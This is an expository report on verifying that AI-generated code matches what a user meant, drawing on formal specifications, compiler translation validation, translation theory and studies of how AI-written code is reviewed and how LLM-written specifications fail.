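# Verifying that natural-language intent survived translation into code or action

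## From a request to a running program: where the meaning can change

People can now get software by describing it in ordinary language. An AI system, usually a large language model that can also run the code it writes, turns the request into a program or a series of actions. This step resembles translation because the meaning should stay the same. Verifying the translation means finding out whether the program does what the person meant, since a program can run perfectly and still do something else. The difficulty is older than AI, because a customer and a human programmer can misunderstand each other in the same way.

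*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of whole numbers. Given [1,2,3,2,4], one person expects [1,2,3,4], with one copy of each number. Another expects [1,3,4], because the 2 occurred twice and both copies should go. In Python, the first reading can be written as `list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))`, which is what a language model typically writes. The second could be `[x for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1]`. Both lines run without an error message, and their results differ only when the list contains a repeat.

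Suppose the numbers are customer numbers from a shop's orders. The shopkeeper needs the first program to write to every customer, and the second to send a discount only to people who have ordered once. If she runs the wrong one, customer 2 misses a letter or gets a discount meant for others, and nothing on the screen looks wrong.

### The links between intent and effects

Several steps lie between what the shopkeeper wants and what happens to her customers. First, she puts her intent, meaning all the behaviour she would accept, into a request. The typical error at this step is to leave something out, such as whether the list must keep its order or whether 17 and 017 are the same customer, because the answer seems obvious or she never thought of the question.

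The system then chooses an interpretation of the request, which may be wrong. Lahiri contrasts a human developer, who knows the business and can talk to the customer, with a language model, which falls back on statistical patterns in its training data. The contrast is a little too sharp for current agents, which can also ask questions, but only if they notice that there is something to ask. The system may also add behaviour that the request didn't call for, such as sorting the customers or dropping blank entries, because similar programs usually do so. These additions can be hard to spot because someone checking the result against her request may look only for the things she asked for.

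Sometimes the system or a person then writes a specification, a precise, checkable statement of what the program must do, not how. Even a specification written to settle an ambiguity can leave something out. Lahiri gives one for the second reading: every number in the output must occur exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input must appear in the output. This correctly rules out [1,2,3,4] but allows [1,1,3,4], because neither condition limits how often a number may appear in the output.

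The typical error in turning a specification into a program is faulty code, such as a loop that stops one item early. Finally, the program runs, and it may do more than compute an answer. It may edit the list, which could be a temporary copy or the shop's only customer file. Lahiri points out that research has concentrated on self-contained functions, while real software has side effects and changes stored data as it runs.

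Later steps do not correct mistakes made in earlier ones. If the system picks the wrong reading of the request, the mistake will reach the customers even if the specification captures that reading and the code implements it flawlessly.

### Faithful, too weak, too strong

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, give intent a mathematical form. Let I be the set of all input-output pairs that the person would accept, and let S be the set of pairs that a specification allows. Then:

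- the specification is faithful if S = I;
- it is too weak if S contains a pair outside I, so that it allows behaviour the person does not want;
- it is too strong if I contains a pair outside S, so that it forbids behaviour the person does want.

A specification can be too weak and too strong at once. If the shopkeeper wants every customer listed once, a specification based on the other reading allows [1,3,4], which omits customer 2, and forbids the correct list, [1,2,3,4].

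The test for a program is slightly different, because a program need not reproduce all of the intent I. A program normally gives one output for each input, while I may contain several acceptable ones, for instance when the order of the list does not matter. If P is the set of input-output pairs that the program produces, the program meets the intent when P lies inside I and covers every input the person cares about.

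Dai and colleagues work through a less obvious case, in which the task is to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or return −1 if there is no such position. For [6,0,1,2,3] the answer is 1, counting positions from 0, because the 0 follows a 6. They had a language model write 30 specifications for this task. The most common one was too weak because it allowed the right answer but also allowed −1 even when such a position existed. It therefore accepted a faulty program that stopped searching one position early and returned −1 for this list. A specification that always requires a position where the numbers fall would be too strong, because it forbids −1 even when the numbers never fall and −1 is correct.

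Papers on the subject usually call these properties "soundness" and "completeness", and the two groups cited here use the words in opposite senses.

| Fault in the specification | Lahiri | Dai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Too weak: allows unintended behaviour | incomplete | unsound |
| Too strong: forbids intended behaviour | unsound | incomplete |

Lahiri calls a specification sound if it never rejects correct behaviour, while Dai and colleagues call it sound if it never accepts incorrect behaviour. Reading one paper's percentage of "sound" specifications with the other's definition would therefore confuse false alarms with missed errors.

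The set I is also an idealization. Dai and colleagues assume that every request has one, and for ambiguous text they take I to be the reading the user has in mind. Often the user has no reading in mind yet. The shopkeeper may not decide how to treat 17 and 017 until someone asks her, and until then there is no fact about which pairs belong to I.

### Verification and validation

In 1984, the software engineer Barry Boehm summed up the old distinction between verification and validation in two questions: "Am I building the product right?" and "Am I building the right product?" In this report, verification means checking a program against its specification, and validation means checking the specification or the program against the intent.

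Verification compares two formal texts, so a computer can do it, and in favourable cases it can produce a proof that covers every possible input. Validation compares a specification with a person's intent. Dai and colleagues note that no automatic procedure can establish that the specification S equals the intent I, because only the user knows I. Lahiri calls the validation of specifications the central bottleneck for the same reason.

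A proof of correctness can therefore establish less than it seems to. Formally verifying a program shows that P lies inside S, but the shopkeeper wants P inside I. For that, S must also lie inside I, meaning the specification must not be too weak, and the proof does not show this. A specification that is too strong is less harmful, because any program that satisfies it still meets the intent. But the check will reject some good programs, and if the specification forbids every acceptable answer to some input, as with the list that never falls, no program can pass.

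### Why compilers have an easier task

Compilers have translated between formal languages for decades, turning programs that people write in languages such as C into instructions that a processor executes. Engineers have two ways to make sure that the translation preserves the program's meaning.

One approach is to prove once that the compiler is correct for every program it could receive. CompCert, a C compiler, has such a proof, which a computer has checked. According to *Enhancing Translation Validation of Compiler Transformations with Large Language Models* (2024), the proof takes a great deal of labour, and every revision of the compiler requires a new one.

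The other way is to leave the compiler unproved and check each of its outputs. Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman introduced this method, translation validation, in 1998. They demonstrated it on a single program, which they translated from a specialized language, Signal, into C, according to *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (2026). *Translation Validation for Security Properties* (2019) sets out the steps. Researchers first give both languages a mathematical meaning in terms of the same observable events. They then define when a compiled program's behaviour matches its source program's. Finally, an algorithm called the validator looks for such a match between a particular source program and its compiled version. If it finds one, the result is a proof, and if the two programs differ, it can return a counterexample.

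The validator may itself contain mistakes. In *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009), Xavier Leroy, who led the work on CompCert, discusses the remedy of proving the validator correct instead of the compiler. This gives an equally strong guarantee and is worthwhile whenever the validator is smaller and simpler than the compiler. EquiVM, a later system described in *Foundational Refinement Proofs*, applies the method to code for the Ethereum blockchain. It produces a certificate that a computer can recheck, and its developers obtained a proof for every contract they tried.

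Translation validation suits AI-written code when the source is a specification, but not when it is a request in English. The method uses a trustworthy checker on each output, so it doesn't require proving a language model correct for every request, which nobody knows how to do. But the checker needs a definition to compare with the program, and English does not assign "remove duplicates" an agreed set of input-output pairs. Programming languages have gaps too, but the C standard says which programs have undefined behaviour, whereas a request doesn't list the points it leaves open. The checks researchers have devised all substitute something for the missing definition: a formal specification, examples that the user has approved, a paraphrase of the program in plain language, or a second, independent translation.

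### How much code AI writes, and who reads it

When people wrote most code themselves, a misreading had to get past at least one person who understood the program. That is becoming less common. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), citing the company's stock-market prospectus, reports that Claude's share of code contributions was over 90% by September and that the daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Volume is a fair measure of how much code there is to read, though Anthropic itself says it is a poor measure of useful work.

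An AI developer is an extreme case. In DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%*, developers at more than 500 organizations estimated in early 2026 that AI generated about 30% of their merged code. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, put the share at 42% in its 2026 survey of over 1,100 developers. Only 48% of those developers said they always verify AI-written code before committing it, though 96% did not fully trust it.

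Records of actual reviews are more informative than surveys, and less one-sided. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) that AI agents opened on GitHub. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, and in 58.8% of the rest the only reviewers were AI agents, so only about 16% had a recorded review by a human. But the projects that attract agents may review less in general. In projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, by the study's counts, humans reviewed about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's.

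On those figures, reviewers leave human code unread almost as often as AI code, but the person who wrote the human code has read it. In the same projects, about a quarter of the human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% of the comments on people's changes.

Other studies found different results. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, looked only at changes that projects had accepted. The share of agents' changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards the rate for human code, about 14%, by early 2026. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on human code. Agarwal and colleagues also found that for 40.1% of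 agents' changes, the only person to look was the developer who had set the agent to work, against 21.5% for human code. The comparison between agents' code and human code reverses depending on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer. A second person is better at finding faulty code, but the developer who made the request is the right person to check whether it was misread, since nobody else knows the intent. This works only if the developer reads the code and can follow it, and some people who direct coding agents have no programming experience.

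Many pull requests are only skimmed, according to customer reports in Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), which announces a commercial reviewing tool. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey, sponsored by a vendor of AI code review, of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. In the survey, 47% said their organizations rely on AI agents to review the code those same agents wrote, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones. Automated review does find faults. When Anthropic looked back at earlier failures of its claude.ai website, it calculated that its reviewer could have stopped about one in three of the bugs responsible. But a reviewer that looks for bugs and security flaws has no grounds to flag `list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))` unless it is also told what the shopkeeper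 wanted the list for.

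## What translation theory says about loss, and how far it applies to programs

A compiler can be checked because there is an agreed definition of what its source code means. Translators between human languages have never had such a definition for their texts, so scholars of translation have thought hard about what a translation loses and when the loss matters. The classic accounts do not concern software, and this section applies them to code only by analogy. The analogies suggest where to look for errors in a program, but they are not evidence of how often AI systems make them.

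### Keeping the form or keeping the effect

The linguist Eugene Nida worked with Bible translators, whose readers often lived in cultures very different from the original one. In *Principles of Correspondence*, Nida (1964) argues that no translation can be fully exact, because no two languages match in what their words mean or how they arrange them. Translators therefore have to choose what to match. Formal equivalence keeps as much as possible of the original's form and content. Translators render nouns as nouns, translate a given word the same way every time, and keep idioms literal, with footnotes. Dynamic equivalence aims to produce about the same response in readers of the translation as the original produced in its first readers.

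In the New Testament, Paul tells the Romans to greet one another with a "holy kiss". A formal translation keeps the kiss and adds a note that this was a customary greeting. Nida's example of a dynamic translation, by J. B. Phillips, has them give one another "a hearty handshake all around". Most translations fall between the two. Where meaning and style conflict, Nida gives meaning priority, though not mechanically.

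Suppose the shopkeeper who wants duplicates removed from her customer numbers describes the job as going down the list, checking each number against the ones above it, and crossing it out if it is already there. A literal program would use one loop inside another. The usual Python line, `list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))`, produces the same list without following her procedure. For a program, "equivalent effect" means the same output for every input, an exact definition that it never had for the Bible. Form can still matter, however. The literal version takes roughly a hundred times as long when the list is ten times longer. An auditor, though, may want a tax program to follow the regulation step by step, so that she can compare the two line by line.

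Nida also warns that closely related languages mislead translators through "false friends", such as English *demand* and French *demander*, which just means to ask. Programming languages borrow many English words and have false friends too. Python's `round` turns 2.5 into 2, because it rounds halves to the nearest even number, and `range(1, 10)` stops at 9. These can mislead someone who knows no Python but thinks she can follow the code because she recognizes the words.

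### Purpose and the brief

In the late 1970s the German scholar Hans Vermeer proposed a different standard, the purpose for which the client wants the translation. He called this purpose the *skopos*, from Greek, and Reiß and Vermeer (1984) built a general theory on it. Schäffner explains in the encyclopedia entry *Skopos theory* that the theory ranks its rules. The purpose comes first and determines how to translate. Next, the translation must make sense to its intended readers in their situation. Last, it must keep some relation to the source text. Fidelity to the source is one legitimate purpose among others. So no text has a single correct translation, and a translator who doesn't know the purpose can't properly begin.

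Translators learn the purpose of a translation from a brief. In *Defining Translation Functions*, Nord says the brief should state or imply who will read the translation, when, where and in what medium, and why it is being produced or read. She prefers the word "brief" because it suggests a barrister, who receives instructions but decides as the expert how to carry them out. In her main example, a Spanish estate agent wants a brochure for seaside apartments translated into German, English and French to hand to holidaymakers already in the town. The purpose is to sell, so the translators should adapt the text to what those readers expect. If a buyer later sued the agent, the court would need what Nord calls a documentary translation, which informs its readers about the Spanish text itself.

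Some experimental evidence supports using a brief. Kayano and Sugawara (2025), in *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment*, compared five English versions of investor-relations texts from 33 listed Japanese companies. One was the company's official human translation, and another came from a language model whose prompt included details such as purpose, audience and style. Experts who marked errors and users who ranked the versions both rated that model's version highest, above the official translation. An automatic quality measure scored the output of a conventional machine translation system higher. But the official translations lost points for style, so the brief may have improved the presentation more than it protected the meaning.

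"Remove the duplicates from my customer list" also needs a brief. If the shopkeeper is posting a catalogue, she wastes a stamp on each missed duplicate, and she might be happy with one copy per household. If she is adding up what each customer owes, treating 17 and 017 as the same customer could charge one person for another's purchases. Nord observes that experienced translators often need no detailed brief, because they know what a certain kind of client usually wants with a certain kind of text. A coding agent can also predict what people usually want, but it may have no information about this shop.

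Critics of the theory, among them Werner Koller and Peter Newmark, object that it weakens the authority of the source text. Koller would measure every translation against the source, whatever its purpose. The objection also applies to software. Suppose the shopkeeper asks for each customer number once, and the system guesses that she is posting catalogues and merges everyone who shares an address. It has disobeyed a clear instruction for the sake of a plausible purpose, and it may have merged separate customers, such as a landlord and a tenant. A sensible limit is for the system to rely on the purpose only where the request leaves something open, and to ask the user before departing from what the request states.

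### What a language must express

Some gaps in a request are invisible until someone translates it. The linguist Roman Jakobson explains why in *On Linguistic Aspects of Translation* (1959). Any language can convey anything, if necessary in a roundabout way, but languages differ in what their speakers *must* convey. To put "I hired a worker" into Russian, a translator has to specify whether the hiring was completed and whether the worker was a man or a woman, though an English speaker might find the question about the worker's sex irrelevant or even indiscreet. The translation also loses information, because the Russian version will not show whether it was "a worker" or "the worker".

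Some languages have one grammatical form for exactly two things and another for more than two. A translator putting "She has brothers" into such a language can avoid guessing, as Jakobson describes, by writing "She has either two or more than two brothers", which is accurate but unnatural. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, a 2026 paper on judging machine translation, holds that a faithful translation should keep a genuine ambiguity if the target language allows it naturally, but that in some cases every natural translation may commit to something the source did not state. A reader who sees only the translation may have no way of noticing this, because the sentence is fluent.

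Programming languages require answers to a great many questions that English speakers never consider. Suppose the shopkeeper asks, "Who was my best customer in November?" If `totals` is a table of names and amounts spent, a programmer might write:

`max(totals, key=totals.get)`

If Ana and Ben both spent €90, this line returns whichever comes first in the table. If nobody bought anything in November, it stops with an error. The code that fills the table must also define when November ends. An order placed in Berlin at half past midnight on 1 December still belongs to November in UTC, the standard time many servers use. The shopkeeper didn't mention ties, empty months or time zones, but the program handles each in a specific way.

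A programmer can imitate the "either two or more than two" solution by returning everyone who tied for first place. That is also a choice, and the rest of the program must then handle several names instead of one. A specification can leave more open than a program because it can require only that nobody spent more than the customer shown. Either Ana or Ben would meet that requirement.

Not every such addition is a mistake. A translator into Russian who guesses that the worker was a woman has written something false if the worker was a man. A program that shows Ana does no harm if the shopkeeper would have been equally happy with Ben. But the choice matters if she is giving a prize to her best customer and Ben knows what he spent.

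Programs also leave things out. If the shopkeeper had added "because I want to send them a present", the line above would be the same. A programmer could put the reason in a comment, but the computer would ignore it. Jakobson notes that an isolated sentence translated back and forth between English and Russian could lose all its original content, and that less is lost as the context grows richer. Back-translation, which turns a program into plain language so that its author can check it, has the same problem, because nobody can recover the shopkeeper's reason from the call to `max`.

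### Accuracy against naturalness

The sentence about "either two or more than two brothers" is accurate but odd. Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem about this kind of conflict in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*. They describe a translation system as a rule Q that gives the probability of each possible translation y of a source text x, and then define three quantities.

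- **Accuracy** is A(Q) = −E[Δ(x, yʳ, y)]. The function Δ measures how far the meaning of the translation y departs from the source x, from a reference translation yʳ, or from both. E stands for the average over all texts, and the minus sign makes higher values better.
- **Naturalness** is N(Q) = −D(Q_y, R_y). Here Q_y is the distribution of everything the system writes, R_y is the distribution of ordinary text in the target language, and D is a statistical distance that equals zero only when the two are identical. A perfectly natural system scores 0, and nobody could reliably tell its collected output from ordinary writing.
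- **The accuracy-naturalness function** is A(N) = max A(Q), taken over all systems whose naturalness is at least N. It gives the best accuracy that any system can reach at that level of naturalness.

The first part of the theorem is that A(N) is non-increasing, so the best possible accuracy never goes up as the required naturalness goes up. The second is that A(N) is concave if D is convex in its first argument. Convexity here means that when two systems share the work, the distance of their combined output from ordinary text is at most the average of their separate distances, weighted by their shares.

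A stricter demand for naturalness can only rule out systems, so the best one left cannot be more accurate than before. The curve of best accuracy against naturalness is also concave. Suppose the most accurate system is chosen at each of two levels of naturalness, and a coin toss decides which of them translates each text. The mixture's accuracy is the average of the two accuracies, and convexity guarantees that its naturalness is at least the average of the two. The curve therefore never dips below a straight line between two of its points. Once it starts to fall, each further equal step in naturalness lowers accuracy by at least as much as the step before.

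This does not yet prove a conflict, because a flat line is also non-increasing. If the output of the most accurate system had exactly the distribution R_y, that system would be perfectly natural too. One could guarantee this by defining R_y as whatever the most accurate system writes. Flamich and colleagues rule that out by also requiring that the standard of natural English not depend on the source language. Otherwise, what counts as natural English could differ between translations from German and translations from Japanese. With an independent standard, an exact match would be a remarkable coincidence. The premise is a reasonable view about what "natural" should mean, but the theorem does not establish it.

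They also prove a version that measures naturalness against human translations. Suppose that source texts can have more than one translation, and that the most accurate system for one collection of texts exactly reproduces the distribution of human translations. Then there are slightly different collections for which the most accurate system, by the same measure, does not reproduce that distribution exactly.

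One example is the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett". "My teacher is nice" is natural English, but it loses the fact that the teacher is a woman, which the ending *-in* conveys. "My female teacher is nice" keeps that fact but sounds unnatural.

To apply the formula to this example with invented figures, suppose that people writing in English mention a teacher's sex 1 time in 100, and that a system translating sentences about a *Lehrerin* adds "female" in a share m of them. Its accuracy is m, and the distance D is the gap between m and 0.01. The best accuracy at naturalness N is then A(N) = 0.01 − N, for N between −0.99 and 0. A perfectly natural system (N = 0) keeps the teacher's sex in only 1% of the sentences, and a system that always keeps it has a naturalness of −0.99.

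The theorem concerns a system's output as a whole, so it cannot show that a particular translation must have lost something. A person might well write "my female teacher" once, to distinguish her from a male colleague. The system stands out because it writes this every time. Flamich and colleagues do not define naturalness for a single sentence, and they note that many sentences have translations that are both accurate and fluent.

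To test the curve in practice, they had a language model write 1,024 German translations of each English sentence in a test set, then picked the best candidate for each sentence under many different weightings of accuracy and naturalness. The resulting curve sloped downward and was concave, as predicted. This is weak confirmation, because choosing candidates by a weighted sum produces a curve of that shape from almost any set. Better evidence comes from their comparison of real systems from WMT, an annual machine translation competition, based on errors marked by human annotators. Accuracy and fluency improved together among the weaker systems, but among the best systems, higher accuracy tended to come with lower fluency, most clearly from English into German and from Japanese into Chinese.

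*Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation* (Lim, Vylomova and colleagues, 2024) compared different translations of the same source sentence and found that, for most sentences, human raters gave lower fluency scores to the translations they judged more accurate. For example, one system translated "I issued you a refund of the book" with the everyday German verb for "gave" and scored higher on fluency, while another used the exact verb in a formal tense and scored higher on accuracy. Over the whole WMT collection, however, the two ratings rose together, with a correlation of 0.39, presumably because easy sentences do well on both, so the overall correlation hides the tradeoff within individual sentences.

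The weight given to accuracy or fluency affects which system looks better. Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, found that in 26–33% of pairs of competing systems, one system was more accurate and the other more fluent. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, propose that evaluators set the balance deliberately instead of letting it depend on which systems are being compared.

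In software, customary code corresponds to fluent phrasing. Suppose the shopkeeper wants duplicates removed but the *last* copy of each number kept, because the list is in order of purchase and she cares about recent customers. For [1,2,3,2,4] she expects [1,3,2,4]. The customary line, `list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))`, keeps the first copy and gives [1,2,3,4]. The correct but less usual line, `list(dict.fromkeys(reversed(numbers)))[::-1]`, reverses the list, removes the duplicates and reverses it back. A language model that has seen the customary line many times may write it anyway and lose the requirement to keep the last copy, just as the teacher's sex was lost in translation.

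Flamich and colleagues did not study programs, but their definitions could cover code if R_y were the distribution of code that people ordinarily write. The conflict would matter less for code, because a computer runs unusual code as well as customary code, so a programmer who gives up naturalness loses only readability. The theorem cannot establish whether language models actually sacrifice unusual requirements to produce customary code, which has to be tested by experiment.

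### Where the comparison fails

A program is in some ways easier to check than a translated text. Two competent readers can disagree about what an English sentence means, but the rules of Python fix what `dict.fromkeys` does with any list of numbers. Only the request is vague, and once someone has settled what the shopkeeper wants for a given list, the program's result can be checked without further interpretation.

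A user can also test a program by running it. Nida admits that translators are not always sure how the original audience responded, and nobody can test a new version of Paul's letter on first-century Romans. The shopkeeper can run two candidate programs on [1,2,3,2,4] and compare the results. But each run covers only one input, and if the program sends letters to customers, she can't take them back.

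The person who made a request is also usually available to explain what they meant, unlike Paul, whom translators can't ask about the holy kiss. The shopkeeper can answer a question about 17 and 017 in a few seconds, but someone has to think to ask it.

Programs are harder than translated texts in one respect, because a computer can't catch small mistakes by working out what the author must have meant, as human readers do. Someone who reads "deliver by 31 November" will realize that the date does not exist and call to ask. A program given the same date may stop with an error, or it may change the date to 1 December without warning.

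### When there is no settled intent

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that questioning someone can never settle what they mean, at least when translating between human languages. In his best-known example, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. She guesses that the word means "rabbit". But whenever a rabbit is present, so is an undetached part of a rabbit, and the translation "undetached rabbit part" fits everything the speaker says and does just as well.

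The linguist could point to the rabbit's ear and then its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A yes would seem to favour "rabbit" over "rabbit part", since the ear and foot are different parts. Quine replied that she must first translate the expression for "is the same as", which might mean "is part of the same rabbit as". He concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right.

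Noam Chomsky objected that this is just a normal problem in science, where the evidence always fits more than one theory. Quine answered that translation is worse off, because rival translations would remain even if we adopted one theory and so fixed every physical fact about the world. Other critics, including John Searle, reject the conclusion because it would also apply to our own words, and then we wouldn't know what we ourselves mean. Quine did not deny that people translate successfully in practice. They choose "rabbit" because it makes communication go smoothly.

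Examples can also fail to settle which program someone wants. If the shopkeeper confirms that [5,6,7] should give [5,6,7], her answer fits both readings of "remove duplicates", keeping one copy of a repeated number or dropping all of them. This is only a shortage of evidence, of the kind Chomsky had in mind, and a single list with a repeat will separate the readings. A closer parallel to the rabbit is a pair of programs that give the same output for every list, one with nested loops and one with `dict.fromkeys`. No example could reveal which of them she "really" meant, but if she cares only about the resulting list, the difference doesn't matter. Defining intent as a set of acceptable input-output pairs avoids much of Quine's problem, because the definition leaves out whatever lies behind the behaviour.

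This definition does not remove the separate problem of indecision. Suppose the shopkeeper has never decided how to treat 17 and 017, and the system shows her one list that merges them and one that keeps them apart. She makes the decision only when she picks one, so her answer could depend on the presentation. She might merge the two if she saw 017 next to an obvious typing error, but keep them separate if she saw it next to an old invoice in another person's name. Both answers would be sincere, but asking her would have helped to create the intent that the program then has to meet.

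Many errors in translating intent into code are errors on any reading, because people do know what they want in many respects, as Quine's critics insist about meaning. Suppose the shopkeeper might still settle on any of several sets of acceptable behaviour. An output that belongs to all of them is right, and one that belongs to none is wrong, whatever she decides later. If she has asked for duplicates to be removed from [1,2,3,2,4], then [1,2,3] is wrong under both readings because it has lost the 4, and so is the unchanged list. The faulty search program from Dai and colleagues' example, which misses the drop from 6 to 0, is also wrong on any sensible reading of its task.

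The remaining outputs, such as [1,2,3,4] and [1,3,4], belong to some of the sets but not others. If she has a reading in mind, one of these is already wrong, and asking her will show which. If she doesn't, using a check that marks either list as correct or incorrect means making the decision for her.

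## Writing the intent down as a formal specification

A formal specification can define what a request in English leaves undefined, and a computer can then check the program against it. Few programmers used to write specifications, because doing so was slow and took training. Language models can now write them in seconds, but it is harder to tell whether those specifications match what the user meant.

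Suppose the shopkeeper wants to thank the customers who ordered in both November and December. She has a list of customer numbers for each month and asks for the numbers on both lists.

### From one example to a complete description

Lahiri orders specifications by how much of the intended behaviour they cover. The smallest is a test, which gives one input and the expected output:

`common([3, 4, 5, 6], [5, 7, 4, 10]) == [4, 5]`

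A computer checks the test by running the program, and a pass guarantees the right answer only for these two lists. Even a single test can be too strong. This one rejects [5,4], which is just as good if the shopkeeper doesn't care about the order.

A runtime contract applies to every input. It has a precondition, which the input must meet, and a postcondition, which the output must then meet. In Python, a programmer can write a postcondition as a line that stops the program if the condition is false:

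`assert all(x in november and x in december for x in result)`

The computer checks this line whenever the program runs, which takes some time. A pass guarantees that this particular result meets the condition. If a result fails the check, the program stops before any letters go out, but the shopkeeper discovers the fault only when her own lists trigger it.

Programmers write logical contracts in languages made for proof, such as Dafny and Verus, the latter of which adds specifications to Rust. These contracts can include conditions on every whole number, which no runtime check could test one by one. A program called a verifier tries to prove, without running the code, that every input meeting the precondition leads to an output meeting the postcondition. If it succeeds, the guarantee covers lists of any length. A failure is less conclusive, because the code may be wrong or the verifier may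 have missed a proof that exists.

Some specifications are complete enough for a tool to generate the program from them. Lahiri's example is 3DGen, which produces parsers, the code that reads incoming network messages and rejects malformed ones. AI agents translate the public English-language standard for a message format into 3D, a language for describing such formats, and correct their translation using automatically generated tests. A compiler, EverParse, then turns the description into C or Rust code that provably follows it and cannot access memory it shouldn't. 3DGen has produced parsers for 20 formats, including DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses.

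Nobody has to verify such a parser separately, but its proof takes the 3D description as given. If the agents misread the English standard, the parser will implement their misreading. The agents also start from unusually good requests, because people who write internet standards, unlike the shopkeeper, try to settle every detail in advance.

### The common elements of two lists

Finding the numbers that two lists share is also a task in a published collection of Dafny programs. GPT-4 wrote a specification for the task with two conditions. The core of the first is `x in result ==> (InArray(a, x) && InArray(b, x))`, which requires every number x in the result to be in both lists, `a` and `b`. The second forbids duplicates in the result. The researchers who built the collection reviewed its specifications by hand and rated this one "strong", their highest grade.

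Yet a program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets both conditions, because an empty list contains nothing that could break them. A verifier would certify this program even though it thanks nobody. The arrow `==>` in the first condition means "if … then", so the condition requires only that any number in the result is in both lists. The shopkeeper also needs every number in both lists to be in the result. Replacing the arrow with `<==>`, "if and only if", fixes the specification.

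The reviewers' mistake is understandable, because both conditions are true of the correct answer and comparing them with the task reveals nothing wrong. To notice the fault, a reviewer has to think of a wrong answer that also meets them. A specification for sorting can have the same fault. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) point out in *claimcheck* that if a specification only requires the output to be in order, an empty list satisfies it.

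### Testing a specification without a program

A computer can look for wrong answers of this kind. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, describes an automatic measure that needs a few tests but no working program. For the common elements it goes as follows:

1. Take a test whose correct output is known, such as [4,5] for the lists [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10].
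2. Write a dummy program that receives these lists and returns [4,5], and ask the verifier to prove that it meets the specification. If the proof fails, the specification appears to forbid a correct answer.
3. If the specification accepts the correct output of every test, alter each output in up to five ways, for example by dropping a number or inserting a random one. Ask the verifier about each altered output. This time the proof should fail.
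4. Calculate the share of altered outputs that the specification rejects.

If T₁ is the set of tests with altered outputs and T₂ is the subset that the specification rejects, the score is |T₂| / |T₁|. A specification that accepts every output scores 0.

GPT-4's specification rejected [6], because 6 is in only one of the lists, but it accepted [4] and [5]. It scored 0.6. Dropping one number was enough to expose the missing condition, so the alterations didn't have to include the empty list.

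Lahiri's tool could handle 64 of the 153 specifications in the collection. With a few exceptions, those that human reviewers had rated strong scored above 0.66 and those they had rated weak scored below it. At least two more "strong" specifications were too weak. One, for a program that finds the largest difference between two numbers in a list, accepted any answer at least as large as the correct one. The tool also found mistakes in the tests, including one that gave the cube of 5 as 25.

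For "remove duplicates", GPT-4's specification kept one copy of each number, but the tests expected every copy of a repeated number to be removed. The measure correctly flagged the specification, but only because whoever wrote the tests had already chosen an interpretation.

The score can't reveal a misunderstanding that the tests don't cover. The collection has three tests for the common elements, and none of their six lists contains the same number twice. A rival specification that required a number to appear twice in the result if it appeared twice in both lists would therefore accept and reject the same outputs on these tests as the repaired specification, and get the same score. But under the rival specification, the shopkeeper could send a regular customer several letters instead of one.

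The score also depends on how the outputs are altered. Random changes are often easy to reject, and Lahiri later wrote that altered outputs should resemble the mistakes people and AI systems make. When a task has several right answers, an altered output may be one of them, so a faithful specification can score below 1. The method also counts a failed proof as a rejection, although verifiers sometimes fail for other reasons. For instance, confirming that 97 is prime means ruling out every divisor between 1 and 97, which verifiers don't readily do for specific numbers. This was one reason the tool couldn't handle more of the collection.

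### How often generated specifications are wrong

In an early study in 2024, Endres and colleagues had language models write postconditions for Java functions with known bugs. Lahiri reports that these postconditions caught one in eight of the bugs. Daikon, an older tool that infers conditions from a program's behaviour, had missed some of the bugs they caught. But a postcondition that catches one bug can still allow many others.

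*Beyond Postconditions* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2025) applied a stricter standard. GPT-5 wrote ten contracts for each of 164 small Python problems, working from the description alone. A verifier then spent up to a minute looking for an input that the contract should have excluded or on which a correct program would violate it. It found none for 81.1% of the contracts. The researchers then tested the contracts that passed against faulty versions of each program, typically about 55 per problem. Of the contracts that passed the first check, 39.5% rejected every faulty version when the researchers supplied inputs known to trigger the faults, which is about a third of all the contracts GPT-5 wrote. The figure fell from 39.5% to 29.9% when the verifier had to find such inputs itself.

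With an older prompt that requested only a postcondition, 13.0% passed the first check instead of 81.1%, mainly because the model didn't state which inputs the function was meant for. In one example from the older method, a program finds the largest prime factor of a number. The postcondition required the result to be a prime factor but didn't require it to be the largest, so for 12 it allowed 2 as well as 3.

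Rejecting all 55 faulty programs is a hard test, and a contract that misses one of them may still be useful. In a second experiment, Richter and Wehrheim used mistakes people had made in programming exercises. The verifier could find 19 of these bugs with specifications written by people and 14 with GPT-5's contracts.

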